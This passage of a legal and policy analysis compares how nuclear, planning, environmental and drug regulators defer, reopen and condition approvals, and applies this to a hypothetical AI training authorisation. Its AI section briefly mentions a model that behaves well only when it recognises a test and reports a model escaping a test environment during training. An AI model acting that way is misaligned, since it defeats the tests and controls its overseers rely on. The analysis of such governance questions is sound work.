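In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved construction of a commercial reactor for the first time in nearly a decade. The plant, in Kemmerer, Wyoming, belongs to a TerraPower subsidiary. Like Fermi 1, it is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium, and it is going through the traditional two-step process, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor* (2026). In its Federal Register notice (2026), the NRC used the language of the fourth finding, stating that there is reasonable assurance that safety questions "will be satisfactorily resolved by the completion of construction".

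Containment is one such question. Most American reactors sit inside a thick building that can withstand high pressure. TerraPower plans a "functional containment", a series of barriers that together hold in radioactive material. It argues that its sodium-cooled reactor needs no pressure-resistant building because sodium stays liquid near atmospheric pressure. In December 2025, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the NRC's staff had left the final judgement on this approach to the operating licence stage. He argued that adding a conventional containment would be impractical by then.

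Lyman's objection is a more specific version of Douglas's. Some deferred questions can be resolved cheaply, for example with a different valve or a lower power limit, and an authority can insist on such changes late without much difficulty. If fixing a problem would mean rebuilding the plant, the authority will in practice have to choose between accepting the design and abandoning the project. The regulation does not distinguish between these two kinds of question, although the word "reasonably" leaves room to do so.

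### Germany's provisional judgement on the whole plant

German nuclear law licensed a reactor through a series of partial permits, each giving final approval to one portion of the work. Under the country's nuclear licensing ordinance, the authority could grant a partial permit only if a preliminary examination showed that the entire plant would meet the conditions for construction and operation. Lawyers call this the provisional positive overall judgement. It resembles the American finding that the plant can operate without undue risk, but it is a binding part of each partial permit. It holds at later gates unless the detailed examination of a later part, or a change in the facts or the law, leads to a different result.

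When the authority approved the foundations, it could therefore leave the details of the cooling system for later, but only if it had examined the whole plant and expected the plant to pass. The plant it examined also had to be the one the company intended to build.

The ministry responsible for the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, near Koblenz, failed to do this. When it issued the first partial permit in January 1975, the plan was already changing. The builders moved the reactor building about 70 metres and altered the layout because of a geological fault under the site. On 9 September 1988 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the permit because the ministry had based its overall judgement on the old design and had not made one for the new design when it let work begin. The plant, which had cost about seven billion marks and had been in commercial operation for just over a year, shut down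 at once.

In 1990 the ministry issued a new first permit for the finished plant. The courts annulled that permit too, with the final ruling in 1998, because the ministry had not investigated the earthquake risk adequately. The operator's application to decommission the plant, *KMK Genehmigungsantrag vom 18.12.2002* (2002), states that the plant will not run again and lists the permits that covered it, starting with the second.

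This case complicates the argument about sunk costs. The judges closed a working power station despite the money spent on it, but the ministry approved the same plant again once it was standing, as Douglas would have expected. A reviewer that took no part in the first decision may find it easier to disregard the investment. But the German test took 13 years to work, and by then the plant was already running.

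### Surveys and fixed limits in English planning

English planning law allows councils to defer a great deal, as the reserved matters in *Barker* and *C G Fry* showed. It is stricter about information a council needs to know whether a project will seriously harm the environment. In *Regina v Cornwall County Council ex p Hardy* (2001), the council gave permission to extend a landfill site where bats might have been living in old mine shafts. Its planning committee wanted further surveys to make sure the work would not harm the bats, but it made the surveys a condition of the permission instead of requiring them before it decided.

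The High Court held that the council could not do this. The surveys might have revealed significant harm to the bats, so the committee needed the results before it could conclude that there were no significant nature conservation issues. The project also required an environmental impact assessment, on which the public has a right to comment before the council decides. The results of a survey carried out under a condition would have come too late for the public to comment on them.

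*Hardy* does not forbid every later survey. In *Jones v Mansfield District Council* (2003), which concerned an industrial estate, the Court of Appeal accepted that a council may know enough to rule out significant effects even though some details are missing and surveys are still to come. Whether a survey can wait depends on its purpose. A council with good grounds to think that a site holds few bats can ask for a later survey to decide where to put the bat boxes, but not to find out whether there is a colony that should have stopped the project.

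Two cases about a business park in Rochdale dealt with projects whose design was still open. In the first, *ex parte Tew* (1999), the developer had assessed the effects of an illustrative plan, but the outline permission did not require the developer to follow it. The High Court quashed the permission because the developer could have built something quite different from what it had assessed. The developer applied again with a schedule that limited the type and amount of building in each part of the site, and with conditions that tied later approvals to those limits. The court upheld the new permission in *ex parte Milne* (2000).

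Planners now call this method the Rochdale envelope. The developer fixes the outer limits of the project and assesses the worst effects that any design within them could have. An offshore wind developer that has not yet chosen its turbines might set a maximum height and number. A few tall turbines might be worst for the view and many small ones worst for the seabed, so the developer has to assess both. The council can then leave the choice of turbine for later, because it has already considered the worst harm any permitted choice could do. A developer that wants more freedom must assess a wider range of designs and may have to report worse effects.

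This is a stronger safeguard than the American finding of reasonable assurance, because the authority knows at the first gate how bad the result could be. It works only if someone can identify the worst case, which is much easier for the height of a turbine than for the behaviour of a new kind of reactor.

### When an oil lease commits the government

American law on oil leases focuses on what the authority can still refuse. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that significantly affects the environment. Courts have treated an irreversible commitment of resources as the deadline for that statement.

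*Conner v. Burford* (1988) concerned more than 700 oil and gas leases that the government had sold in two national forests in Montana without an impact statement. The government argued that the sale itself disturbed nothing and that it would review each proposal to drill. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, distinguished two kinds of lease. Some prohibited any use of the surface unless the government later gave specific approval. The statement could wait for these, because the government could still refuse all surface use. The other leases let the government control how a company drilled but not forbid drilling altogether. The court required a statement before the government sold those, because a later one could no longer lead to a refusal.

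Four years earlier, the same court had let the government defer more in *Village of False Pass v. Clark* (1984), a case about a lease sale in the Bering Sea. An Alaskan village feared for endangered whales and wanted the government to analyse a very large oil spill before the sale. A federal statute makes exploration and production separate stages after an offshore lease sale, and a company needs approval for each. The court let the government leave some of the analysis until it knew where a company wanted to drill.

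The argument for waiting is that companies never drill on most leases, so studying every lease in full would waste effort. The Tenth Circuit, which covers several Rocky Mountain states, gave this argument more weight in *Park County Resource Council v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1987) and let the government issue a lease in Wyoming without an impact statement. Challenges to postponing a study have probably become harder to win since 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges should give agencies substantial deference on the scope of these studies. But that case concerned a railway and did not overrule *Conner*.

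*Conner* also shows that keeping the power to refuse does not satisfy every statute. Under the Endangered Species Act, the Ninth Circuit required officials to consider how drilling and production would affect protected animals before selling any of the leases, even those that allowed no use of the surface. The officials said they had too little information, but the court required them to use the information available.

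A power to refuse can also be expensive to use. In 2000 the Supreme Court ordered the government to return $156 million to two companies because a new law had delayed their plans to explore for oil off North Carolina, in breach of their lease contracts. An authority might hesitate to block a project at that cost, even if it has a clear legal right to do so.

### The deferred loss-of-control tests

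Deferring these tests in the invented case looks acceptable under the reasoning in *Conner*, because the authorisation allowed only training and the regulator can still refuse limited release. But that reasoning depends on nothing irreversible happening before the next gate, and a later refusal could not undo the kind of theft that Smith feared.

The American reactor findings are stricter, because the regulator would need a description of the safeguards and a research programme reasonably designed to answer the question by the end of training. The regulator might accept the deferral if the developer could name the tests and explain how it would detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, but would have no basis for reasonable assurance if the developer merely expected someone to invent a method in time.

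The comparison with reactors also favors the developer too much in one respect. A question about a reactor's operation can safely wait until construction ends because a half-built reactor contains no fuel, but a half-trained model may already have dangerous abilities. OpenAI paused training in 2026 after one of its models escaped a test environment. A developer can lose control of a model during training as well as after release, so the regulator should have required some of the tests on versions saved during training.

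The German test would be the hardest to meet. The regulator would have to conclude, before training, that the finished model would probably be controllable enough to release. It would also have to repeat this assessment if the developer changed the training method significantly, because its first judgement would have been about a different model.

*Hardy* is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because the council could have surveyed the bats before it decided, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist. Following the Rochdale cases, the regulator could consider the worst that a model could do within set limits on computing power, tools and internet access, and authorise training only within those limits. The limit on internet access would contain harm the most. The limit on computing power is less reliable, because new techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting can get around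 it.

None of these tests removes the pressure of the money already spent on training. The regulator could reduce that pressure by stating in the training authorisation, before the money is spent, which test results would rule out release. Salvador's proposal gives up some of this protection by setting the deployment requirements only after training is under way.

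## What prevents an authority from reopening a point it has decided?

In the invented case, the regulator learns of a new prompting technique and wants to repeat the cyber assessment it completed at the first gate. The developer asks what gives the regulator the right to do so. Most legal systems require an authority to justify reopening a decided point, but they differ widely in how strong the justification must be.

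### Why decisions stay decided

The main argument for finality is that the risk of reversal deters investment. Suppose a company must spend $100 million on a project that will bring in $130 million if the authority lets it finish. Ignoring interest, the company should start only if it puts the chance of a later reversal below about 23%. At 25% it would lose money on average, so it would drop the project, even though the authority would have let the approval stand three times out of four. Lord Sales made a similar point about housebuilders in *C G Fry*.

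Fairness is also an argument against reopening a decided point. A company that disclosed what it knew and followed the rules has a reasonable complaint if it must pay because officials changed their minds. The complaint is much weaker if the company hid something.

Finally, a proceeding has to end at some point. In *ICC v. Jersey City* (1944), a dispute over railway fares, Justice Jackson warned that no proceeding would ever finish if parties could demand a rehearing whenever "some new trend has been observed, or some new fact discovered". More facts would turn up during the rehearing and justify another one.

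Finality also has drawbacks. An authority that cannot reopen a decision has reason to demand more evidence at the first stage, or to decide as little as possible there. And if only new evidence can reopen an approval, the company that holds the approval has little incentive to look for any.

### The American backfit rule

A backfit is a change that the NRC imposes on a nuclear plant after approving it. eCFR's *Backfitting*, the current text of the regulation, covers changes to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that result from a new regulation or a new staff interpretation of an old one. For a plant going through the two-step process, the rule's protection begins with the construction permit, so TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming has had it since March 2026. But the definition covers only new or different official positions. If the NRC rejects the plant's containment at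 the operating licence stage under standards that already applied, it is deciding a question it had deferred, and the backfit rule should not prevent the rejection.

The rule dates from a period when the NRC and the electricity companies could not agree on what a backfit was. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended a precise definition, a designated official to approve each backfit and a documented analysis showing a substantial increase in protection. The NRC adopted a rule along these lines in 1985. A federal appeals court struck it down two years later because it improperly allowed the NRC to consider economic costs, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The court's objection concerned the basic level of safety that the Atomic Energy Act requires. The revised rule of 1988 weighs costs only for improvements beyond that level (NRC, 1998), and the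 same court upheld it in 1989.

Before the NRC can impose an ordinary backfit, it must show that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant, including those of lost production and construction delays. The NRC also considers whether the change would expose workers to more radiation or make the plant harder to run.

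As a simplified example of the cost test, suppose a modification would cut the yearly chance of a severe accident from 10 to 5 in 100,000, and such an accident would cost $20 billion. If the plant will run for 30 more years, the expected benefit is 0.00005 × 30 × $20 billion, or $30 million, so a modification costing $20 million passes. If the plant has only ten years left, the benefit falls to $10 million and the same modification fails. An old plant can therefore keep a weakness that the NRC would require a new plant to fix. A cheap modification can also fail if it does not add substantial protection.

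Neither part of this test applies in three situations:

- The plant does not comply with its licence, the NRC's rules or orders, or the operator's own written commitments.
- The change is necessary for adequate protection of the public.
- The NRC is defining or redefining what level of protection counts as adequate.

The NRC must still give its reasons in writing and explain why the exception applies, though in an emergency it may act first and document afterwards. It must require any change that is necessary for adequate protection. If there are several ways to achieve that protection, the operator normally chooses between them, and cost can affect only that choice. The rule also forbids the NRC from delaying a licensing decision while it prepares a backfit analysis, so staff cannot use delay to pressure an operator into a change they have not yet justified.

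The exceptions give the NRC considerable freedom because the rule does not define how much protection is adequate. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the agency ordered some American plants to install stronger vents to relieve pressure in the containment. An NRC table lists adequate protection as the ground for the 2012 vent order. A 2013 order for vents that could work during a severe accident relied on the cost test instead. For new instruments in spent fuel pools, the NRC used an "administrative exemption" from its own rule, although this is not among the rule's three exceptions.

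The compliance exception is narrower. When the NRC adopted it in 1985, it said the exception covered operators that had failed to meet known standards because of an omission or a mistake of fact, but not new interpretations of those standards. In 2015, NRC staff told the operator of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois that the plants' analysis of certain pressure-relief valves broke the rules, although the staff had accepted that analysis in 2001 and 2004. The operator appealed within the agency and won in 2016 because the staff had changed their view of what the rules required. An authority can therefore use this exception to reopen a point if it missed a breach, but it must pass the cost test if it has only adopted a stricter interpretation.

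The NRC can require a new study more easily than it can require a change to a plant. According to its guidelines on backfitting, information requests fall under a separate rule, section 50.54(f), and the agency generally has to show only that the possible safety significance justifies the burden of answering. In March 2012 it used this rule to make every operator reassess its flood and earthquake hazards by current methods, and some found hazards beyond those their plants had been designed to withstand. NRC staff then drafted a rule that would have made operators protect their emergency equipment against the reassessed hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The majority did not think the backfit standard justified imposing it on every plant, and left any further measures to case-by-case decisions. As a result, the old design limits largely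 stayed in place after the operators had completed the new assessment.

As of mid-July 2026, the recent overhaul of nuclear regulation had not changed the text of the backfit rule, which the NRC last amended in 2024. In January, however, the NRC (2026) reinterpreted the rule to protect commercial facilities that do not generate power, such as plants that make medical isotopes, and to exclude non-commercial ones.

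### Certified reactor designs

A reactor company can also ask the NRC to certify a standard design before anyone has chosen a site. The certification is a regulation that any later applicant can rely on. eCFR's *Finality of standard design certifications* requires the NRC to treat matters resolved in the certification as resolved when it decides on a construction permit or operating licence, with a narrow exception for waivers. This is the strongest protection against reopening in American nuclear law, because it carries a finding from one approval stage to the next.

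The NRC can change a certified design only by making a new regulation, after public comment, and only if the change does one of seven things:

- brings the design into compliance with the regulations that applied when the NRC certified it
- is necessary for adequate protection
- reduces an unnecessary burden while maintaining protection
- supplies design details that the certification left for checking during construction
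- corrects a material error
- substantially increases safety, reliability or security at a justified cost
- makes plants more standardised

The first ground excludes regulations adopted after certification, so the NRC cannot tighten its rules and then declare the old design non-compliant. The ground for material errors would cover some oversights. The fourth ground is a way to finish deferred work, which shows that even a "final" design may have gaps.

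The NRC faces a harder test for changing a certified part of one particular plant. The change must be necessary for adequate protection or for compliance with the original regulations, not just a substantial improvement at a reasonable cost, and there must also be special circumstances.

The May 2025 executive order on nuclear regulation directed the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has started. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would delete standardisation from the list of grounds and keep the other six, with a matching change to Part 53. This would seldom protect a builder from a safety demand, since standardisation was the ground least connected with safety. A second deletion would make it slightly easier for the NRC to order a change at a single plant, because it would no longer have to consider whether the special circumstances outweigh any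 loss of safety from making that plant different from the others.

Companies would gain more from the parts of the proposal that let them change the design. The builder of two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had to seek approval for many departures from the certified design, some of them unimportant to safety. Under the proposal, a company could depart from the certified design descriptions without approval if the change met set criteria. That is sensible for trivial changes, but it would leave the regulator more tightly bound by the design than the company.

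The proposal would also make some findings final for only a limited time. An early site permit settles most questions about a location before a company applies to build there, and currently lasts no more than 20 years. Power Magazine reports that under the proposal the permit would no longer expire, but findings on time-sensitive matters, such as earthquakes, weather and population, would stay final for only 20 years unless the holder updated them. A similar limit could suit AI, although the period would have to be much shorter.

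None of this is in force yet, so all seven grounds still apply. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date for the final rule. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes a different rule, on the use of data from government test reactors, as the first major reactor rule the agency has completed under the order.

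### Written agreements on drug trials

American drug law can protect a trial's design from being reopened before anyone knows the result. Under 21 U.S.C. 355(b)(5), a company may ask the FDA to agree in writing on the design and size of the trials that will support its application, a process the FDA calls a special protocol assessment. Once testing begins, the agreement can change only if the company consents in writing or the director of the FDA's reviewing division decides that "a substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness of the drug" has emerged since testing began. The director must put the decision in writing, offer the company a meeting and document the issue there.

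If the FDA knew about a weakness in the trial before the first patient enrolled, it cannot use that weakness to withdraw from the agreement later. This gives the agency a reason to examine the trial's design carefully at the start. The agreement does not guarantee approval, because the drug may still fail the trial or cause unexpected harm.

In October 2013, the FDA used the exception to cancel a trial agreement with Amarin, which makes a purified fish-oil drug called Vascepa, even though the trial had succeeded. The trial, called ANCHOR, had shown that the drug lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in patients already taking statins. But large trials of other drugs had meanwhile cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevented heart attacks. The FDA later rejected Amarin's appeals within the agency.

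Amarin then had to wait for a trial of 8,179 patients that directly measured heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The results, reported in 2018, showed that the drug had reduced them by about a quarter, and the FDA approved the wider use in 2019. In 2013 nobody had the evidence of benefit to patients that the FDA had asked for, although the reopening could be seen as having delayed a useful medicine by six years. The agreement had protected Amarin if the FDA changed its mind about the trial, but not if the trial was found to have measured the wrong thing.

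### When an agency changes what it asks for

Most applicants have no such agreement and rely on published guidance. If an American agency then demands something different, the applicant can argue that the agency acted arbitrarily. The leading case, *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), was about swearing at televised music awards. The Federal Communications Commission had for years tolerated isolated, unscripted expletives. It changed its policy in 2004 and applied the new one to Fox's broadcasts from 2002 and 2003.

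The Supreme Court held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons, but need not prove its new policy better than the old one. It needs a more detailed justification if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. The Commission passed this test. In a second ruling in 2012, the Court set aside the Commission's findings against the broadcasters because it had not given them fair notice of the new policy before the programmes aired. An agency may therefore tighten its standards, but it has more trouble punishing conduct that came before the change.

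In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), two companies had applied to sell flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. The law required them to show that this would be appropriate for the protection of public health. FDA guidance had suggested that long-term studies might be unnecessary. In 2021 the FDA refused the applications because they contained no randomised trial, study following users over time, or other sufficiently strong evidence that flavoured products helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones. A federal appeals court thought the FDA had changed the rules after the companies applied.

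The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on the main point. The guidance had never committed the FDA to accepting any particular kind of evidence, so the refusals were consistent enough with it. But the FDA had told applicants that their plans for keeping the products away from young people were important and then had not read them, and the Court sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether that mistake mattered.

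The two rulings give applicants fairly weak protection. An applicant must first show that the agency changed its position, which is hard if the guidance was vague. The agency then only has to give a good explanation for the change. A regulator that wants to remain free to change its position therefore has a reason to write vague guidance, just as a developer under SB 53 has a reason to make vague promises.

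### Promises and withdrawn decisions in Britain and Europe

English courts will sometimes hold an authority to a promise. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had told Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, that a nursing home would be her home for life, and later decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held that she had a "legitimate expectation" and that no overriding public interest justified breaking the promise. The person claiming such an expectation must prove that the promise was clear and unqualified. In *Paponette* (2010), a case from Trinidad and Tobago, the Privy Council held that the burden then shifts to the authority to identify the public interest that it says justifies breaking the promise.

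A legitimate expectation gives limited protection in planning. The House of Lords held in *Reprotech* (2002) that a company could not treat the informal views of a council's planning officer as a binding decision, because planning affects the wider public, who had no part in the discussion. Nor can an expectation release an authority from a statutory duty. If a law requires an assessment before each authorisation, as the Habitats Regulations do, an official's promise to skip it does not bind the authority.

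Under European Union law, an institution may not, in principle, withdraw a lawful decision that gave someone rights, as the European Court of Justice held in *Algera* (1957). The institution may withdraw an unlawful one within a reasonable time, but it must consider how far the holder relied on the decision. In *de Compte* (1997), the European Parliament had recognised a former employee's illness as work-related, then withdrew the decision about three months later because it had misread the definition. The Court ruled that the employee had been entitled to trust a decision that looked lawful, so the withdrawal could not stand. An authority may therefore be unable to withdraw even a recent decision if the mistake was entirely its own.

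National authorities mostly apply their own rules. Under Germany's general statute on administrative procedure, an authority may revoke a lawful permission for the future only on listed grounds. One is that the permission reserved the right to revoke it, as a reopener clause does. Another is that facts arising later would have entitled the authority to refuse the permission, and leaving it in place would endanger the public interest. On the second ground, the authority must compensate the holder for losses from justified reliance on the permission, and must act within one year of learning the facts. It is debatable whether a fact revealed by a better test of an unchanged AI model arose after the permission was granted or already existed.

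### Revocation with compensation

Section 97 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 lets an English council revoke or modify a planning permission by order if it considers this expedient in light of the development plan and other relevant considerations. The council in *C G Fry* still had this power. A council does not have to prove that anything was wrong with the original decision. If the owner objects, the order takes effect only once the government confirms it. The council must act before the building work is complete, and the order does not affect work already done. The council must compensate the owner for wasted spending and other direct losses, including the fall in the value of the land.

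The law thus protects the developer's money more than its project. That seems a fair compromise, since the public benefits from the change and also pays for it, but the council may not want to pay.

The UK Supreme Court considered this problem in a 2012 case about student housing in Wolverhampton. The council had approved four blocks near a depot that stored liquefied petroleum gas, against the advice of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The developer went ahead with three of them. The Executive wanted the council to revoke the permission and argued that it must ignore the cost of compensation. The Court disagreed, because a public body that may act when it considers action expedient may also consider the cost. A British council may therefore leave a known danger in place partly because removing it is expensive. The NRC may not weigh cost in this way where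 adequate protection is at stake, but American reactor owners have no general right to compensation when the agency orders a change.

### New information while a decision remains

The rules described so far limit an authority that wants to reopen a point, but American environmental law sometimes compels a reluctant one to do so. *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) concerned Elk Creek Dam in Oregon, which the Army Corps of Engineers had built to about a third of its planned height. The Corps had finished its environmental impact statement and added a supplement in 1980. Opponents wanted a second supplement because of two newer documents, one suggesting greater harm to fish and the other suggesting that the water downstream would be muddier than the Corps had predicted.

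The Supreme Court held that the duty to consider environmental effects continues after the first approval. An agency must prepare a supplement if major federal action remains to be taken and new information shows that this action will affect the environment significantly, in a way or to an extent that the agency has not already considered. It need not do so for every new piece of information, because its information would always be outdated and it could never decide. A challenger must show that the agency's refusal to prepare a supplement was arbitrary. The Corps won because it had consulted its own and outside experts about the new documents and had reasons for thinking them unimportant.

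In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this duty ends once the federal action is complete. The Bureau of Land Management had approved plans for federal land in Utah, and off-road vehicle use there had since grown sharply. Environmental groups wanted a supplementary study. The Court refused to require one because the federal action was the approval of the plans, which the Bureau had completed. The Bureau would need a new study only if it amended or revised the plans. The increased traffic might have done more damage than anything in *Marsh*, but the Bureau had no pending decision that a study could inform.

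Both cases concern only the duty to study. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency that completes a supplement and finds serious harm may still go ahead. In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its general regulations under the Act, including the one on supplements. Challengers therefore now depend more on *Marsh* and on each agency's own procedures.

### The finished cyber assessment

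The regulator's request to repeat the cyber assessment would probably be allowed under almost all of these rules. A release decision is still to come and the new technique is directly relevant to it, so a court following *Marsh* might even require the regulator to look again. The developer could not rely on legitimate expectation, because a finding that safeguards are sufficient is not a clear promise never to re-examine them. Nor could it claim compensation for revocation, because it has already used its permission to train and the regulator is not taking that permission back.

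The developer would do slightly better under *Fox*. The regulator would be contradicting its own factual finding after the developer had spent heavily on training, so it would have to explain the change in detail. But it can do that, because the forecast was wrong.

A written agreement like Amarin's would protect the developer only if the regulator changed its mind without new scientific evidence. Suppose the two sides had agreed on a set of hacking tests and testing had begun. If researchers then published a prompting technique that the tests didn't cover, the regulator could call it a substantial scientific issue and add a test. But the regulator could not add one for a technique it had overlooked that was already public when the two sides signed.

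The rules on certified designs would give the developer the most protection against reopening. If the training authorisation had the same force as a design certification, the regulator would have to treat the cyber question as resolved at the next gate unless it could show that a change was necessary for adequate protection, or meet one of the other grounds through a formal rule change. Such finality makes sense for a reactor because the NRC has examined a detailed design before certifying it, but the hypothetical regulator had only a forecast to examine.

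Under the backfit rule, the regulator would have to treat the new test separately from any action it takes on the result. The test doesn't change the model, so it resembles the hazard studies of 2012, and the regulator would need only a reason that justified the burden. If the test showed that the model could break into hospital networks despite its safeguards, adequate protection would require stronger safeguards regardless of cost. If it showed a small increase in an already tolerable risk, the regulator would have to prove that stronger safeguards would bring a substantial benefit worth their cost. The developer therefore has a weak case for refusing the test, but a much stronger one for objecting if the regulator also lowers the level of risk it will accept.

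## Can conditions close the gap, and are they met?

An authority that knows its assessment is incomplete can make the missing work a condition of approval. The holder accepts that duty along with the approval, so it has little basis to object later that the authority is reopening a settled point. But this protects the public only if the law allows the condition and the holder does the work.

### What makes a condition valid

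In 1962 an English council let a company use two wartime aircraft hangars as warehouses for ten years, on condition that the buildings were then demolished. The company kept them. The House of Lords held the condition void in *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980). Under the *Newbury* tests, a planning condition must serve a planning purpose, relate fairly and reasonably to the permitted development, and not be so unreasonable that no reasonable council could have imposed it. The hangar condition failed because demolishing two existing buildings was not closely enough related to a temporary change in their use. Government policy also expects conditions to be necessary, precise and enforceable.

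A condition that requires more safety testing should pass the *Newbury* tests if it concerns the risks of the approved project. Such a condition is harder to make precise. If it requires a company to "carry out further testing as appropriate", nobody can say when the company has broken it. Under *Hardy*, a condition also cannot postpone a survey that a council needs to make its decision.

The authority must also choose when the work is due, and it can forbid the holder to go ahead until the work is complete. English planners call this a Grampian condition, after a 1984 case in which the House of Lords let an authority block an industrial development until a nearby road was closed, although the developer had no power to close it. If a developer starts construction in breach of a condition central to the permission, this generally does not count as a lawful start, and the permission may expire.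 Since 2018 a council has usually needed the developer's written agreement to impose a condition that delays the start of construction.

Alternatively, the authority can let the holder go ahead and set a deadline for the work. This changes who suffers from delay. A company that cannot open its factory until it finishes a study loses money every week. Once the factory is running, a late study costs the company little, and the company may prefer never to finish a study that could close the factory. If the company misses the deadline, the authority has to notice the breach, prove it and perhaps shut down something people have come to depend on.

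### Reopener clauses in hydropower licences

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses private and local hydropower dams in the United States for up to 50 years. Under the Federal Power Act, FERC can alter a licence only if the holder agrees, so its standard licence terms obtain that agreement in advance. The terms reserve FERC's power to order reasonable changes to a dam's structures and operation for the sake of fish and wildlife, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

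The clause gives FERC a power but does not require FERC to use it. *California Sportfishing Protection Alliance v. FERC* (2006) concerned a hydropower project that FERC had licensed in 1980 on Butte Creek in California. The government listed the creek's spring-run Chinook salmon as threatened in 1999, and large numbers later died before spawning. Conservation groups wanted FERC to consult the federal fisheries service about the project. The Ninth Circuit held that FERC did not have to, because the company was operating under its existing licence and FERC had taken no new action. A reopener clause that names no trigger therefore depends on the authority's willingness to act.

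A reopener clause also cannot replace an assessment that FERC must complete before it issues a licence. FERC had relicensed the Rock Island dam on the Columbia River while leaving questions about fish to later proceedings. In *Confederated Tribes and Bands of the Yakima Indian Nation v. FERC* (1984), the Ninth Circuit held that FERC had to consider those questions before relicensing the dam. The D.C. Circuit was more lenient in 1992 about a group of projects in the Ohio River basin. It allowed FERC to leave further studies until after licensing because FERC already had substantial evidence for its decisions. On this reasoning, a reopener clause can deal with the doubt that remains after a reasonable assessment.

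### Drugs approved before the confirming trial

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening diseases. A company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, if it is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test that prediction. The FDA has long had the power to withdraw an approval if the company does not conduct the trial with due diligence, according to FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025).

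A trial can be harder to run once the drug is on sale, because patients who can get it from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that might give them the older treatment. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require, "as appropriate", that the trial be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. The FDA must set the conditions for the trial by the day it approves the drug. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, lists enrolment targets and a deadline for the final study plan among the possible conditions. Companies must also report progress every six months.

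The FDA's draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), explains how the agency would use the new power. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval* notes that the agency may sometimes require a company to have enrolled every patient before approval, and may waive the requirement for some rare diseases. Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, said he would not grant accelerated approval without a trial under way, even to a product that showed safety and efficacy, as Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reported. Even with a trial under way, the company may sell the drug before anyone knows the result.

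### Pesticides approved with data to follow

The European Commission approves the active substance in a pesticide, and each country then authorises the products that contain it. Under Article 6(f) of the EU's pesticides regulation, the Commission can approve a substance on condition that the company later submits "confirmatory information". It can do this when new requirements emerge during the evaluation or from new scientific and technical knowledge.

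In 2018 the European Commission's *Commission Report in reply to a further remark from the European Ombudsman* described three uses of this power. Companies often test a substance from a pilot plant, so the Commission may ask for proof that the factory version has the same composition. It may also ask about a problem that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) identified too late for the company to respond. And it may ask for studies that have no agreed method yet. Of 65 approvals and renewals under the regulation, 24 included such a request. The Commission maintained that it had never used the procedure to excuse companies from a study that the rules already required and adequate guidance covered.

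The legal basis matters here as much as it did for late assessments in planning. An older directive, which governed earlier approvals, did not mention confirmatory data. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, seriously doubted that the directive's general references to "requirements" and "conditions" were enough to allow the procedure. She accepted that the regulation does allow it, within strict limits.

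### Interim acceptance of a reactor design

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses reactor designs before anyone builds them at a particular site. In December 2011 it gave interim acceptance to two designs, the EPR from EDF and Areva and the AP1000 from Westinghouse. It listed 31 open issues for the EPR and 51 for the AP1000, and the companies agreed plans for resolving them. ONR would not allow construction of the safety-related nuclear parts of a plant until the company had closed every issue and received final acceptance.

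Design acceptance is not a licence to build. The bar worked because ONR could separately withhold its consent to construction at a licensed site. An American construction permit also identifies open safety questions, but the company may build while it answers them.

EDF and Areva closed their 31 issues within a year and received final acceptance in December 2012. Westinghouse stopped work on the AP1000's 51 issues because it had no British customer, resumed in 2014 and finished in March 2017. Nobody has built an AP1000 in Britain, so no one there lived near one while its issues were unresolved.

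### How much postponed work gets done

The best-known count of late drug trials is *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, published in 2022 by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). It covered all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's main drug centre granted from 1992 to 2021, using data from May 2022. Trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were five to nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. BioPharma Dive reported that common causes of delay were changes in the standard treatment and in who owned the drug.

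The 35 overdue applications are a third of those with incomplete trials but only 13% of all accelerated approvals. Many of the other incomplete trials were not due yet. But the count leaves out trials that companies finished late. A later study, described by HCPLive, found that most of the trials it examined had missed their agreed dates. The researchers added that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays".

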